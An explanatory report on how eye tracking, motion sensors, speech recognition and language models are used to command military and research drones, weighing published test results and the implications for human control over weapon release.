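# Eye tracking, motion capture and voice in military drone control: how multimodal interfaces work, how reliable they are, and what they mean for human control of weapons

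## What does it mean for a person and AI to control a drone together?

A multimodal drone interface lets a person direct one or more drones through several channels, or modalities, such as gaze, gesture, speech and touch. AI software interprets the signals, and in many designs other software plans the route and flies the drone. Armed forces are interested because they want one person to direct several drones, often while also flying a fighter jet or patrolling on foot.

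A drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no one aboard. A person can fly it remotely, software can fly it, or the two can share the work. How they divide it varies widely between systems. The person in charge is called the operator.

### From steering to supervising

Operators usually work at a ground control station, which consists of the screens, controls and software for directing drones. A typical station shows live video next to a map, with readouts for height, speed, fuel and radio link status. The operator steers with a stick or enters waypoints, positions on the map that the autopilot flies to in order. Large military drones need a crew. On the American MQ-9 Reaper, one person flies the aircraft and another operates the camera and other sensors.

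Small drones need less equipment but can demand just as much attention. *HADRON* (Casado Fauli, Malizia and colleagues, 2024) compares the common arrangements. An operator who steers by radio while watching the aircraft has trouble telling which way it is pointing when it is far away. A screen on the controller helps, but it still takes the operator's full attention. First-person-view flying, in which the operator watches live video from the drone's camera, gives a sense of being on board but cuts the operator off from their immediate surroundings, which is dangerous for a soldier in the field.

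When drones are steered by hand, each one needs its own pilot. Better autopilots made supervisory control possible, in which an operator gives goals to an automated system and watches it carry them out. Casado Fauli and colleagues expect an expert to focus mainly on takeoff, landing and malfunctions, which leaves enough attention for several drones. When the crew of another aircraft does the supervising, the military calls it manned-unmanned teaming.

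These ambitions are not new. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *DoD R&D Efforts in Ground-Control Systems* (2018), a speaker on US Army research listed multi-drone operation, manned-unmanned teaming, and multimodal inputs and displays as areas of ongoing work. The same session also discussed a complaint that supervisors still make, that they are "drowning in data, starved for information."

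An operator may also need to switch between steering and supervising within one mission. *TACOS* (Nazzari, Rubinacci and Lovera, 2025), a research system with no military purpose, is designed for a single pilot who sometimes flies one drone directly, sometimes coordinates a group, and sometimes hands a whole task to the swarm. A language model turns the pilot's words into actions at the higher levels.

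### One reconnaissance task, from order to report

HADRON, a project funded by Belgian Defence, shows how a person and AI might divide the work in a military setting. It aims to let novices fly one drone safely and experts operate several. Total autonomy is expressly not a goal, according to the project's home page, the Royal Military Academy's *HADRON*. *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language and AI-Based* (De Cubber and Doroftei, 2026) describes how such a system would process a spoken order, but the paper is conceptual and reports no trial. The table below follows one of its sample orders, "observe the area north of the building", through the design and adds the object detection that Casado Fauli and colleagues planned for the same project.

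| Stage | What the operator does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Speaks or types one short instruction | Converts speech to text |
| Interpretation | Checks the result, if the screen shows it | Turns the words into a structured record: type of task, place, time, stated limits |
| Planning | Nothing | Assembles a plan from ready-made steps: fly to the area, fly an observation pattern, hold position or return |
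| Safety checks | Nothing | Blocks plans that bring drones too close together, exceed a drone's abilities or enter a no-fly area |
| Review | Inspects the plan; can confirm or change it | Summarises the planned actions |
| Flight | Watches; can re-task or abort | Flies the plan and reports progress in terms of the mission |
| Detection and report | Judges the sighting and decides what to do | Finds and tracks people and vehicles, labels them friendly, enemy or unknown, and announces them |

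De Cubber and Doroftei deliberately limit the planning stage, letting the software carry out only types of task for which it has a template. They note that a fixed grammar or a narrow context of use makes a language system less flexible, while an open-ended system can respond erratically and so cause incidents. They accept a narrower range of orders so that the operator can predict the system's behaviour.

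Even with a template, a command can be ambiguous, because there may be two buildings and "north" sets no limit on distance. De Cubber and Doroftei want the software to avoid unstated assumptions, but it has to get the missing distance from somewhere, and they leave better handling of ambiguity to future work. The safety checks would not catch a plan to observe the wrong building, because such a plan can still be safe to fly. Only the operator's review of the summary could catch the mistake before takeoff. De Cubber and Doroftei write that the operator can "inspect, confirm, or re-task", but they don't specify whether the drones wait for confirmation.

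The detection stage also calls for some caution, because the software sorts the scene before the operator looks at it. Casado Fauli and colleagues want the labels to steer the operator's attention towards possible threats, which is useful when a camera produces hours of video. But an operator who makes every decision may still be basing those decisions on a machine's classification.

### In, on and out of the loop

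Whether drones must wait for a person's approval is part of a standard distinction in writing on military automation. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene.

These labels fit individual functions better than whole aircraft. On practically every modern drone, the autopilot makes constant small corrections to keep the aircraft level without anyone approving them, so the human is out of the loop for that function. The same drone may follow its route with a human on the loop and need explicit permission to fire.

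A missile test in July 2026 combined human and software control in this way. A YFQ-44A, a jet-powered drone that Anduril builds for the US Air Force, fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert. Mark Shushnar of Anduril described the sequence in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). The drone took off, and Anduril's software took in a target track (a running estimate of a target's position and direction). An operator then told the drone to engage, and it fired, so a human was in the loop for the decision to shoot.

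The Air Force treats that as a principle. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release a weapon rests "exclusively with a human operator". In the same statement, General Dale White credits the drones with carrying out the weapon sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters", but the statement doesn't limit how broad those parameters can be. The two remarks are easy to reconcile if the pilot approves firing a particular missile at a particular target immediately, but this would be much harder if the pilot could authorise shots at anything that enters a block of airspace during the next ten minutes.

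In on-the-loop control, the operator's veto is useful only if they have time to notice a problem, decide what to do, and get a message to the drone before it acts. If jamming cuts the radio link, or the drone completes the action within a second, the operator is out of the loop in practice, even if the designers call the system on-the-loop.

### Why designers turn to gaze, gesture and speech

When software flies the drone, much of the operator's effort goes into instructing the software and finding out what it has done. Conventional controls make this harder than necessary, mainly because the operator's hands and eyes are already busy.

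Casado Fauli and colleagues plan voice commands for HADRON with a soldier on foot in mind. A tablet suits a commander who stays in one place, but a soldier on the move needs both hands. The spoken commands would cover takeoff, landing, flying to a waypoint and starting a stored mission. They also plan spoken replies, because the operator already has to watch the camera picture, the map and the warnings. Hearing status reports through an earpiece slightly reduces how much the operator has to look at.

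For gesture control, they prefer gloves with motion sensors to cameras that watch the hands, because they doubt that cameras would work well with a moving operator. The glove commands would cover takeoff, landing, thrust, tilting and turning. The operator would therefore use gestures mostly to steer, which means flying one drone by hand again.

The other complaint is about menus. Setting up a task for several drones on a conventional screen can mean entering waypoints and parameters for each one. In *stop operating drones start commanding swarms*, Malloy Aeronautics promises that a single operator can direct a swarm in spoken or written language without working through layers of interface. The company is describing its own product, so this should be read as a sales claim.

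Gaze is appealing because operators already look at the things they want to give orders about, so an eye tracker can in principle replace the cursor. A specialist quoted in an article on Aerosociety, the Royal Aeronautical Society's website, describes how this might work in a fighter. The pilot would look at an item and press a dedicated button on the throttle or stick to select it. This is explicit input, a signal the operator deliberately gives as a command.

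The same eye tracker can also record pupil size and blink rate, from which software may estimate fatigue or mental workload. This is called implicit sensing, because the pilot isn't deliberately giving an order. It raises different questions from explicit commands, since people can withhold a command but have little control over their pupils. Some designers would also use implicit signals to guide the aircraft. *TagTeam* (2022), an early prototype project, proposes wearable sensors that track a person's attention so that drones can respond to it, using cues as slight as a frown or a shake of the head.

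People can easily credit a new modality with benefits that come from automation. In De Cubber and Doroftei's design, the operator can speak or type a one-sentence order, and software expands it into a flight plan either way. Most of the saving comes from that expansion. An experiment that compares a joystick with spoken mission orders changes both the modality and the level of automation, so if the spoken orders were faster, we would not know which change was responsible.

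Adoption has been slow. Casado Fauli and colleagues judged in 2024 that gesture, voice and multimodal control had shown promising first results but had not spread widely. Two years later, De Cubber and Doroftei noted that gesture, multimodal and augmented-reality interfaces often need controlled environments to work.

### Where practice stands in late 2026

Armed forces have conventional equipment in service: ground stations, handheld controllers and, for fighter pilots, helmets that project flight and targeting information onto the visor. BAE Systems, a British defence company, says more than 1,000 of its helmet displays are in operation across ten nations. These helmets are mature products, but they are not established as a way to direct drones.

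Drone wingmen are further along than most of the interfaces that might control them, and they are still in testing. The US Air Force calls them Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) and has two types, Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A. Both received approval for production in June 2026, and Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032 Now In*, reports how many the service now plans to have. The tests have come quickly since then:

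- In September the YFQ-42A was flying alongside crewed fighters, with real teaming trials still ahead, as Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, reported.
- By 10 November CCAs had flown in formation and practised long-range air combat tactics under software from the company Shield AI, according to Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.
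- The YFQ-42A then fired a missile of its own, again at a digital target. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported the shot on 1 December.
- Three days later Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *Τα μη επανδρωμένα μαχητικά YFQ-42A και YFQ-44A της USAF στην πρώτη τους*, a Greek magazine report, described both types joining crewed fighters in Emerald Flag, their first large-scale exercise.

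In December 2025, Australia's air force used an MQ-28 Ghost Bat drone to hit a real flying target, according to Breaking Defense.

These tests provide much more information about the aircraft than about control by gaze, gesture or speech. In their accounts of the July shot, neither the Air Force nor Anduril described the controls the operator used. When reports mention the interface, it tends to be a touchscreen. The US Navy announced in January 2026 that F-35 pilots had controlled drones from tablets during training, according to Sampson (2026) in *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen, BAE bets on new*. BAE's concept for the Eurofighter Typhoon also relies on a large cockpit display, according to Aviation Week's *BAE Systems Exploring Typhoon And CCA Control Concepts*.

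Voice control of several drones by one operator is at an earlier stage. HADRON's published designs describe what such a system should do, and Malloy Aeronautics advertises one, but neither source reports measured results from a military exercise.

BAE Systems has so far only demonstrated its Project Intuity helmet, which it first showed in public at the Farnborough airshow on 20–24 July 2026. Its product director said that the technology would let pilots "command fleets of drones in the skies". BAE Systems' *Project Intuity demonstrator* lists the helmet's present features as a visor display with twice the area of current ones, head tracking, and three-dimensional audio that makes a warning seem to come from a particular direction. All of these except head tracking give information to the pilot. BAE Systems' *Future of fighter pilot helmet technology to be unveiled at Farnborough International*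 (2026) describes eye tracking as a capability still to "explore and mature", and neither description mentions voice or gesture commands. Sampson adds that BAE has not named an aircraft programme for the helmet or a date for its entry into service.

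## How are eye movements, body movements and speech turned into commands?

Eye trackers, motion sensors and microphones produce streams of numbers. Software finds the relevant part of the stream, compares it with the commands the operator might have meant, and chooses one, such as "select this drone" or "climb". Other software may check this candidate command, reject it or combine it with a signal from another channel before the drone acts.

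People look around, move their hands and talk without meaning to give a command. Each input channel therefore needs a rule for deciding when a look, movement or word counts as a command, and much of the design work goes into that rule.

### Eye tracking

Most eye trackers use pupil-corneal reflection. A small lamp, usually infrared, shines on the eye and produces a bright reflection on the cornea, the eye's clear front surface. A camera films the eye, and software locates the reflection and the centre of the pupil. When the eye turns, the pupil moves in the image but the reflection barely does, so the offset between them shows which way the eye is pointing. If the head shifts slightly, both move together and the offset changes little.

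The software then converts this offset into a point on the display. Eyes differ in shape, so the operator first has to calibrate the tracker by looking at several marks in known positions, and the software fits a formula that links each measured offset to the right mark. The formula stays valid only while the eye, camera and display keep the same arrangement, which is a problem for trackers worn on a moving head. *Current Status of Gaze Control Research and Technology Literature Review* (Hollomon, Kratchounova and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reports that helmet-mounted trackers lost their calibration when the helmet shifted. It also describes a 2015 experiment by Thomas, Biswas and Langdon, in which people who pointed with their eyes started moving the cursor sooner than people with other devices, but then lost the time they had gained because of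 inaccuracy and drift.

Even a well-calibrated eye tracker is slightly off. Manufacturers state the error as an angle, and its size on the display is the viewing distance multiplied by the tangent of that angle. At 65 cm, a normal distance from a desk monitor, an error of 1 degree is about 1.1 cm, or 42 pixels if each pixel is 0.27 mm wide. If the monitor shows a map on which 50 cm represents 10 km, the estimated gaze point could be more than 200 metres from the place the operator is looking at, so gaze alone could not reliably separate two vehicles that close together. Better hardware reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The tracking glasses in *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) have a stated accuracy of 0.6 degrees, which is still about 25 pixels at the same distance.

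A tablet or laptop camera can also estimate gaze from the appearance of the eyes and face, without any special lamp. This is cheap but much less accurate. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning-Based Gaze-Tracking and Its Application in Quadrotor Control on Mobile Device*, put the usual error of such methods at six to ten degrees, or roughly 7 to 11 cm on the monitor in the example. That is accurate enough to tell whether someone is looking towards the top or bottom of the screen, but not which icon they mean. *Eye-Tracking Technologies for Facilitating Multimodal Interaction in Aviation Environments* (2025), a review from a European fighter-cockpit project, rules the method out for cockpits for now because of bright light and the camera's limited field of view. It also notes that head-mounted trackers allow natural movement but become cumbersome over long periods.

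#### From looking to selecting

The eyes move in quick jumps called saccades and rest between them in fixations. Software usually detects a fixation by checking whether successive gaze points stay within a small area. In a 1984 cockpit-simulator experiment that Hollomon and colleagues describe, Calhoun, Arbak and Boff required the gaze to be within 2 cm of a switch's centre for three out of five consecutive samples, so that one noisy measurement didn't break the selection. The switch then lit up, and the participant confirmed the choice with a joystick button or a spoken response. Only two trained people took part, but selecting an item by gaze, showing the user which item is selected and requiring a separate action to confirm it is still a sensible template.

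Hands-free systems often use dwell time instead, selecting an item once the operator's gaze has rested on it for a set period. Without this delay, operators would select everything they looked at, a problem researchers call the Midas touch.

The right delay is hard to find because a short one feels immediate but can trigger commands when the user is only reading. In experiments that Jacob published in 1993, dwell times of 150 to 250 milliseconds felt immediate to users. Jacob found no case in which a dwell time above 750 milliseconds was useful, possibly because people don't normally look at one spot for that long. But Fitts, Jones and Milton found in 1950 that pilots' fixations during instrument landings lasted about 0.6 seconds on average, so a pilot who only wanted to know the altitude would trigger a 250-millisecond selection well before looking away.

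A short dwell is therefore acceptable for harmless selections, such as bringing up a drone's fuel state, but it is a poor way to give an order. Jacob reached a similar conclusion and used a button instead of a longer dwell for choices that were difficult to undo. Designers can also draw a ring that fills up while the gaze rests on an item, which gives the operator a chance to look away before selecting it. Istance and colleagues tried a "snap clutch", in which a quick glance past the edge of the screen switches gaze control off or changes its function. It helped with some tasks in a virtual world, though this test, too, had only two participants, both expert players.

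In 1987, Ware and Mikaelian found that pressing a button to select a target by gaze was faster than using a dwell time of 400 milliseconds at every target size, but produced more errors. Selection also slowed when the targets shrank from 1.5 to 0.75 degrees across (about 1.7 to 0.9 cm when viewed from 65 cm). An interface designed for gaze therefore needs large, well-separated items, which a crowded tactical map doesn't have.

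#### Steering by eye

People can use their eyes to steer a drone as well as to select things. Hollomon and colleagues summarise a test by Hansen and others in which ten experienced gamers controlled two of a drone's movements by gaze and two with a keyboard. They crashed only twice in 40 trials. The most reliable arrangement used gaze for turning and forward speed, but participants still rated a mouse as easier and more reliable than gaze.

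Hu and colleagues built a tablet system that works with coarse gaze estimates. The drone's video fills the screen. Looking above or below the centre makes the drone climb or descend, and looking left or right makes it turn. The control value is the gaze point's distance from the centre line multiplied by a constant, so the drone moves faster when the user looks further from the line. Tilting the head moves the drone sideways, and a slider on the screen moves it forwards or backwards.

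Two features keep the operator from steering by accident while looking around. A ring around the centre marks a dead zone where gaze has no effect, and gaze control works only while the operator holds down an on-screen button. The operator therefore still needs both hands, one for the button and the other for the slider.

Five people flew a real quadcopter through six obstacles using gaze control and a joystick, with 20 attempts per method. All five were faster with the joystick, by about 16% on average. With gaze control, the flight path was somewhat smoother and about 4% shorter, although one person's was longer. Hu and colleagues take the shorter, smoother paths as a sign of better control. But they had capped the gaze system's forward speed for safety, and a slower drone would tend to fly more smoothly under any controls.

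*Impact of Gaze-Based Interaction and Augmentation on Human-Robot Collaboration in Critical Tasks* (2025) found that people did better in simulated remote-control tasks with a display that emphasised parts of the scene than with direct control by gaze, which the study measured from head direction. It concluded that head direction reliably shows where attention is but isn't the best way to steer in critical tasks. Hollomon and colleagues reached much the same view of eye movements eight years earlier, recommending gaze as a supporting channel alongside others.

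### Motion capture

Motion capture measures the position and movement of the head, hands or body. The sensors differ mainly in what they measure directly and what software has to work out.

| Sensor | What it measures | What it requires | Characteristic problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several fixed cameras with markers | Position of each marker in three dimensions | A prepared room | A marker vanishes when too few cameras can see it |
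| Single ordinary camera | A flat image of the hand or body | Adequate light and a clear view | Movement towards or away from the camera is hard to judge |
| Depth sensor | Distance to each visible surface | A clear view at fairly short range | Fingers can hide behind the hand |
| Inertial sensor | Acceleration and rate of rotation | Something worn on the body | Small errors add up over time |
| Sensor glove | Bending of the fingers, often with inertial sensors for the hand | A well-fitting glove | Readings vary between wearers |

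Marker systems are the most precise of these but the least portable. *OAA* (Henry, Graff and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people guide a drone by voice, used 12 fixed cameras to record positions 100 times per second. This setup works in a laboratory, but a soldier on patrol could not use it.

All camera methods suffer from occlusion, which happens when something blocks the view, such as a tree, another person or the operator's own body. Software may use a hidden hand's earlier movement to estimate where it is, but the estimate gets worse the longer the hand stays hidden. *An Intelligent Human–Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Interaction Approach in Real Time* (Müezzinoğlu and Karaköse, 2021) gives occlusion and changing light as reasons to use gloves instead. HADRON's planners also prefer gloves.

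#### Drift

Worn sensors need no line of sight, but software has to infer orientation from movement. A gyroscope measures how fast something is turning, and the software adds up those rates to calculate the current angle. If the gyroscope has a constant error of *b* degrees per second, the calculated angle is wrong by *b × t* degrees after *t* seconds, a growing error called drift. An error of 0.1 degrees per second produces 6 degrees of drift in a minute.

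Position estimates are far worse, because the software has to integrate acceleration twice. A constant acceleration error *a* produces a position error of ½*at*² after time *t*, so an error of 0.01 metres per second squared becomes 18 metres after a minute. Gesture systems with a single inertial sensor therefore normally use the direction a hand is pointing rather than its location.

Other measurements can limit drift in the angle. An accelerometer senses gravity to find which way is down, and a magnetometer acts as a compass. However, military vehicles contain a lot of steel and electric currents, which disturb compasses. When a vehicle turns, a sensor on the operator's hand also turns, even if the operator keeps still, so the software needs a second sensor on the vehicle to subtract that motion.

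#### Recognising a gesture

A classifier then assigns the measurements to one of the gestures in its list. Müezzinoğlu and Karaköse recorded 25 gestures from 20 people aged 22 to 63, using gloves that measured finger bending and hand movement. They used the smallest and largest recorded values to rescale each reading to a range from 0 to 1, then compared four standard classifiers.

A support vector machine was the most accurate classifier, at 98.02%. It draws the boundary between two gestures as far as possible from the examples of either. A nearest-neighbour classifier was the fastest, taking 1.22 milliseconds. It finds the stored examples most similar to a new reading and picks the most common label among them.

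These figures come from fairly clean data. The researchers discarded the first and last 3% of each recording so that an incomplete movement at either end wouldn't distort the result. In use, an operator moves continuously from one gesture to the next, and the system has to handle those transitions. The commands went to a simulated drone.

A classifier also has to handle movements that aren't gestures. If its only options are the 25 gestures, it will classify a nose scratch as whichever gesture is closest. Designers can reject low-confidence results, choose gestures that people rarely make by accident, and ignore commands that make no sense in the drone's current state. Yoo, Na and colleagues (2022) did all three in *Motion Estimation and Hand Gesture Recognition-Based Human–UAV Interaction Approach in Real Time*.

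#### A thumb sensor and a camera

Yoo and colleagues divided the commands between two sensors. The operator controls continuous movements, such as flying forwards, turning or climbing, by pointing with an inertial sensor worn on the right thumb. For occasional commands, such as taking off, landing or stopping, the operator shows a camera a hand sign with the left hand. Coloured thimbles on the fingers make the signs easier to recognise.

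At the start, the operator points forwards and holds still for five seconds, and the system stores the average direction as its reference. It then treats a thumb within 20 degrees of the reference on all three axes as the command "move forward". With the illustrative drift of 6 degrees per minute, a thumb pointing straight ahead would appear to leave that range after a little over three minutes. The sensor contains a magnetometer, which should slow the drift, but the test flights were too short to show how well it works over a long mission.

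The camera system learned its six hand signs from about 2,500 images of nine people. It ignores a sign unless it is at least 90% confident, and it accepts only commands that fit the drone's state. For example, it accepts only the start command when the motors are off, while a drone in the air can be told to stop, return or land. Since "stop" is a camera command, an operator steering with the thumb apparently has to switch modes before giving it, which seems like a poor design because "stop" is the most urgent command.

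In the thumb test, accuracy ranged from 91% for turning right to 100% for moving right and for descending. Yoo and colleagues write that ten people each tried every gesture 30 times, which would make 300 attempts per gesture. Several of the percentages don't match a whole number of successes out of 300, so some attempts are probably missing from the totals.

Ten novices then flew a course in a simulator with both the gesture system and a joystick, after equal practice. Their average lap time was 2 minutes 16 seconds with gestures and 2 minutes 35 seconds with the joystick, a saving of 19 seconds, or about 12%. Nine were faster with gestures, and one was 12 seconds slower. Two people, who saved 51 and 43 seconds, accounted for about half of the total time saved. The other eight saved 12 seconds on average.

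The result suggests that pointing is easier to learn than two joysticks in the first minutes of flying. Yoo and colleagues don't report which controller each person used first, so practice on the course may have affected the times. They also tested only people who didn't already know how to fly, and a trained operator has much less to gain from a controller that is easy to learn.

### Speech recognition

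A conventional speech system detects that someone is speaking, reduces the sound to a few useful measurements, matches those to words, and then checks whether the words form a sensible command. *In-Vehicle Speech Recognition for Voice-Driven UAV Control in a Collaborative Environment* (Park and Geng, 2023) describes such a system for a pilot who directs several drones from a crewed aircraft.

#### Detecting speech

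The simplest speech detector measures loudness. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Real-Time UAV Control* (Choutri et al., 2025) describes a system for English and Arabic commands that divides sound into 100-millisecond frames of 1,600 samples each. The system averages the squared samples in each frame and passes on only frames whose average is above a threshold. Other loud sounds can also pass this threshold, so the system also filters out frequencies outside the range of 300 to 3,400 hertz.

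Finding the end of a sentence takes time because the system has to wait to see whether the speaker continues. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), which describes a voice-controlled walking robot, treats a pause of 0.8 seconds as the end. A shorter pause would make the robot react sooner but could cut off a person who hesitates. This delay comes before recognition starts, and papers that report only computing time leave it out.

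The system also has to distinguish speech meant for a drone from speech meant for a colleague. Park and Geng give each drone a name, such as Alpha or Bravo, which the pilot says to open a connection. The system sends only the words that follow the name to that drone for recognition.

Some systems search speech for only a few keywords. *Normalise or condition?* (2026) puts a small recogniser on the drone, where it examines the latest second of sound every 100 milliseconds. It acts when the averaged probability of a command exceeds a threshold, 0.7 by default. Lowering the threshold catches more commands but also produces more false alarms.

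#### From sound to words

Much of the information in raw sound doesn't help identify words, such as the pitch of the speaker's voice. Feature extraction reduces each frame to a short list of numbers. Choutri and colleagues use mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a standard choice. To calculate them, the software measures the energy in frequency bands that are spaced more finely at low frequencies to match human hearing. It then takes the logarithm of each value and applies a cosine transform, which summarises the overall shape of the spectrum in a few coefficients.

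The acoustic model compares these features with the sounds of known words. The recogniser looks for the word sequence *W* that maximises *P(X|W) × P(W)*, where *X* is the list of features. *P(X|W)* is the probability of those features given the words, and *P(W)* is the probability of the words before the features are considered.

Park and Geng tested two kinds of acoustic model, a hidden Markov model and a deep neural network. A hidden Markov model represents a word as a chain of states, each with its own typical features, and calculates how well the recorded sound fits a path along the chain. They built one chain for each word and gave it as many states as the word has phonemes, or distinct speech sounds. For commands of five words or more, recognition was 96.9% with these chains and 94.2% with chains of a fixed length. The deep neural network learns a more complicated relationship between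 features and speech sounds.

Fifty speakers recorded about 300 commands and 400 individual words, three times each. In each round, the researchers trained the hidden Markov model on 45 speakers and tested it on the other five, so the test voices were new to it. On average, the hidden Markov model recognised 98.2% of whole commands and the neural network recognised 98.4%.

The difference in speed was much larger. On a modest laptop, chosen to resemble a drone's computer, the hidden Markov model took at most 0.1 seconds per command, while the neural network took between 2 and 9 seconds. On a better laptop, the neural network took less than one second. Park and Geng had too little data to train the network on their own recordings and used a public collection instead, so the two methods weren't compared on equal terms. Still, the hidden Markov model was good enough for a drone with a small vocabulary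 and little computing power.

All the recordings came from a clean environment. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of performance in a cockpit, where engine noise mixes with the speech and stress changes the speaker's voice.

#### Grammar and mission state

Military aviation officials told Park and Geng that commands should consist of one to five words. This limit makes it possible to store every permitted command in a tree. "Report" can lead to "loiter", for instance, and "loiter" to "altitude" or "duration". Any path from the start of the tree to an end point is a valid command.

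Suppose the pilot says "report loiter altitude", but the acoustic model rates "route" as slightly more likely than "loiter". Taking the best match for each word gives "report route altitude", which is not in the tree. The system therefore searches the three best candidates for each word for the most probable combination that the tree allows. "Loiter" was the second choice, so it finds "report loiter altitude". For a five-word command, the system might have to check 3⁵ = 243 combinations, but it usually finds a match early.

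This step raised average recognition from 98.2% to 99.4%, cutting errors by about 65%. Recognition improved most for long commands because they contain more words that could be misrecognized.

The tree can only correct mistakes that produce an invalid sentence. If the pilot asks for an altitude of 3,000 and the system recognises 7,000, the error goes uncorrected because both commands are grammatical. Corrections are also guesses about which valid command sounds closest, so a wrong guess produces a valid command that the pilot did not give.

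Park and Geng's last check is whether the command fits what the drone is doing. They divide a mission into tasks such as takeoff, reconnaissance and landing, and link each command to the tasks in which it is allowed. For example, a drone on reconnaissance rejects "ready for launch" and informs the pilot. In a simulation, the system accepted all 100 suitable commands and rejected all 100 unsuitable ones. This showed that the software follows its table of rules, but the test did not show whether the table is right.

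The table could also block commands the pilot intends. In one test, the drone rejects a landing command during a shooting task. This protects against misrecognition, but a pilot who wants the drone to land would first have to end the shooting task.

### How people speak without a script

A fixed grammar requires the operator to remember the permitted phrases. Henry and colleagues studied how people guide a drone without a script. They put the two students in each pair in separate rooms. One student could see a target in a virtual copy of the flying area and gave spoken directions. The other flew a small drone with a gamepad but couldn't see the target. Twenty-nine pairs completed 338 flights, and another ten pairs did a similar task in which a person walking with closed eyes took the place of the drone.

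Henry and colleagues divided each trial into three phases based on movement. In the orientation phase, the drone turned towards the target and hardly advanced. The guides left long silences and used turning words more often than in later phases. During the approach, the drone covered most of the distance and the guides spoke least. In the final adjustment, the guides gave 58% of all their instructions, many softened with phrases like "a little". The pattern was broadly the same when the guides directed a walking person.

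The researchers assumed that each flight had three phases and told their algorithm to find exactly two changes. When they split the flights into equal thirds instead, the phases explained the differences in speed much less well, so the boundaries the algorithm found seem to reflect something real. But the evidence comes from French-speaking students who were talking to a human pilot. People may speak differently to a machine, especially one that has misunderstood them before.

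Spoken commands are hard to interpret because the same words call for different actions at different times. "Left a little" might mean a metre during the approach and a few centimetres near the target. The system of Choutri and colleagues climbs by 0.5 metres when the operator gives no height. In the guidance experiment, the target had a radius of 15 cm, so a step of that size could easily overshoot it. Henry and colleagues suggest that a drone could estimate the current phase and adjust its movements accordingly, but they haven't tested this in flight. When they tried to find the boundaries between phases from speech alone, their estimates differed from the boundaries in the movement data by medians of 6 and 10 seconds.

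Henry, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Voice Intent Recognition for Spontaneous Human-Drone Interaction with Naive Users*, used the same recordings to test a neural network trained to turn sound directly into one of six directions or "no command", without transcribing the speech. On 250 clear commands, it was right 93% of the time and needed 7 milliseconds of computing. A conventional system, which transcribed the speech and then interpreted the text, was right 79% of the time and took 202 milliseconds. These times were measured on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, the direct method took 106 milliseconds.

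Many of the network's mistakes involved left and right. It once took "à gauche" (to the left) for "up", probably because the speaker's vowel resembled the one in "haut". The student pilots also made mistakes, responding to 16% of clear instructions with a movement other than the one requested. The network's error rate looks less alarming by comparison, although some of the pilots' errors may have been slips on an unfamiliar gamepad.

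The direct method can only choose among the outcomes it was trained on. Seven outcomes are enough to move a drone around a room, but an order such as "observe the area north of the building" involves a place and a task, and most recent designs use language models to handle such orders.

### What language models change

A large language model can replace the fixed grammar. The system still transcribes the speech, then gives the model the text and a list of actions the drone can take. The model picks the action that best matches what the operator said, even if the wording is new.

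*AI-Powered Auditory Control and Augmented Reality Interfaces for UAVs* (Gehlen, Schmitz-Hübsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice control system for military and rescue drones, tested at Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute. The system used OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper and the language model GPT-4 to turn speech into commands. It chose the right command for 595 of 600 sentences, including long and roundabout requests that did not contain the command word. For example, an operator could give the command "search" by saying "survey the surrounding area" or "begin scanning".

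That is an improvement over a grammar that accepts one phrase per command, but the test was easy in other respects. There were only six commands, a language model wrote the sentences, and a speech synthesiser read them out. The system also discarded details from some sentences. One asked the drone to locate "the object we discussed", and the correct result was "search". The system identified the type of task without having to establish what the drone should look for.

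In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) gave their model the harder task of identifying both the action, from 13 possibilities, and the drone or team that should carry it out. The model could also extract details such as a location, and it attached a confidence score that determined whether the system acted or asked again. It was small enough to run on a local computer.

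The model got both the action and the addressee right in 70.5% of cases with clean sound and 62.9% with added noise. With clean sound, it identified the action 91.5% of the time but the addressee only 75.4%, partly because speech recognition confuses "two" with "too" and "red" with "read". Ameri and colleagues had told the model to expect such mix-ups, and without that instruction it got both right in only 50.6% of cases. They also deliberately left the drone's name out of some commands to imitate an overloaded operator. Even so, a system that gets almost three in ten commands wrong in good conditions is hard to call dependable. The voices were also synthetic, based on recordings with 11 regional accents.

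#### Delay and computing

Language models need more time and computing power than a word tree, although published delays vary widely. Henry and colleagues, in their paper on direct recognition, put the response time of language models at 4 to 8 seconds, far too long for steering. Choutri and colleagues report 300 to 500 milliseconds for their whole chain. Such figures can cover different steps, so they may not be directly comparable. In the walking robot, transcription alone takes about 0.8 seconds through an online service or 1.2 seconds on a local computer, before the language model begins.

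Designers can save time by restricting what the model writes. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes TypeFly, a system whose model writes in a small language with instructions such as "take off", "move" and "rotate". It produces a plan in under 500 milliseconds, about ten times faster than systems that let the model write any program. A delay of nearly half a second matters little when the operator is assigning a search area, but it can be a problem when they are telling the drone to stop.

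Where the model runs is at least as important for military use. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) notes that current systems still depend heavily on cloud computing, so they need a network connection, which an enemy can jam. Choutri and colleagues describe their system as fully offline in their conclusion, but elsewhere in the paper they say that only speech recognition and safety checks run locally. The language models that interpret the command and write the flight code run on remote servers.

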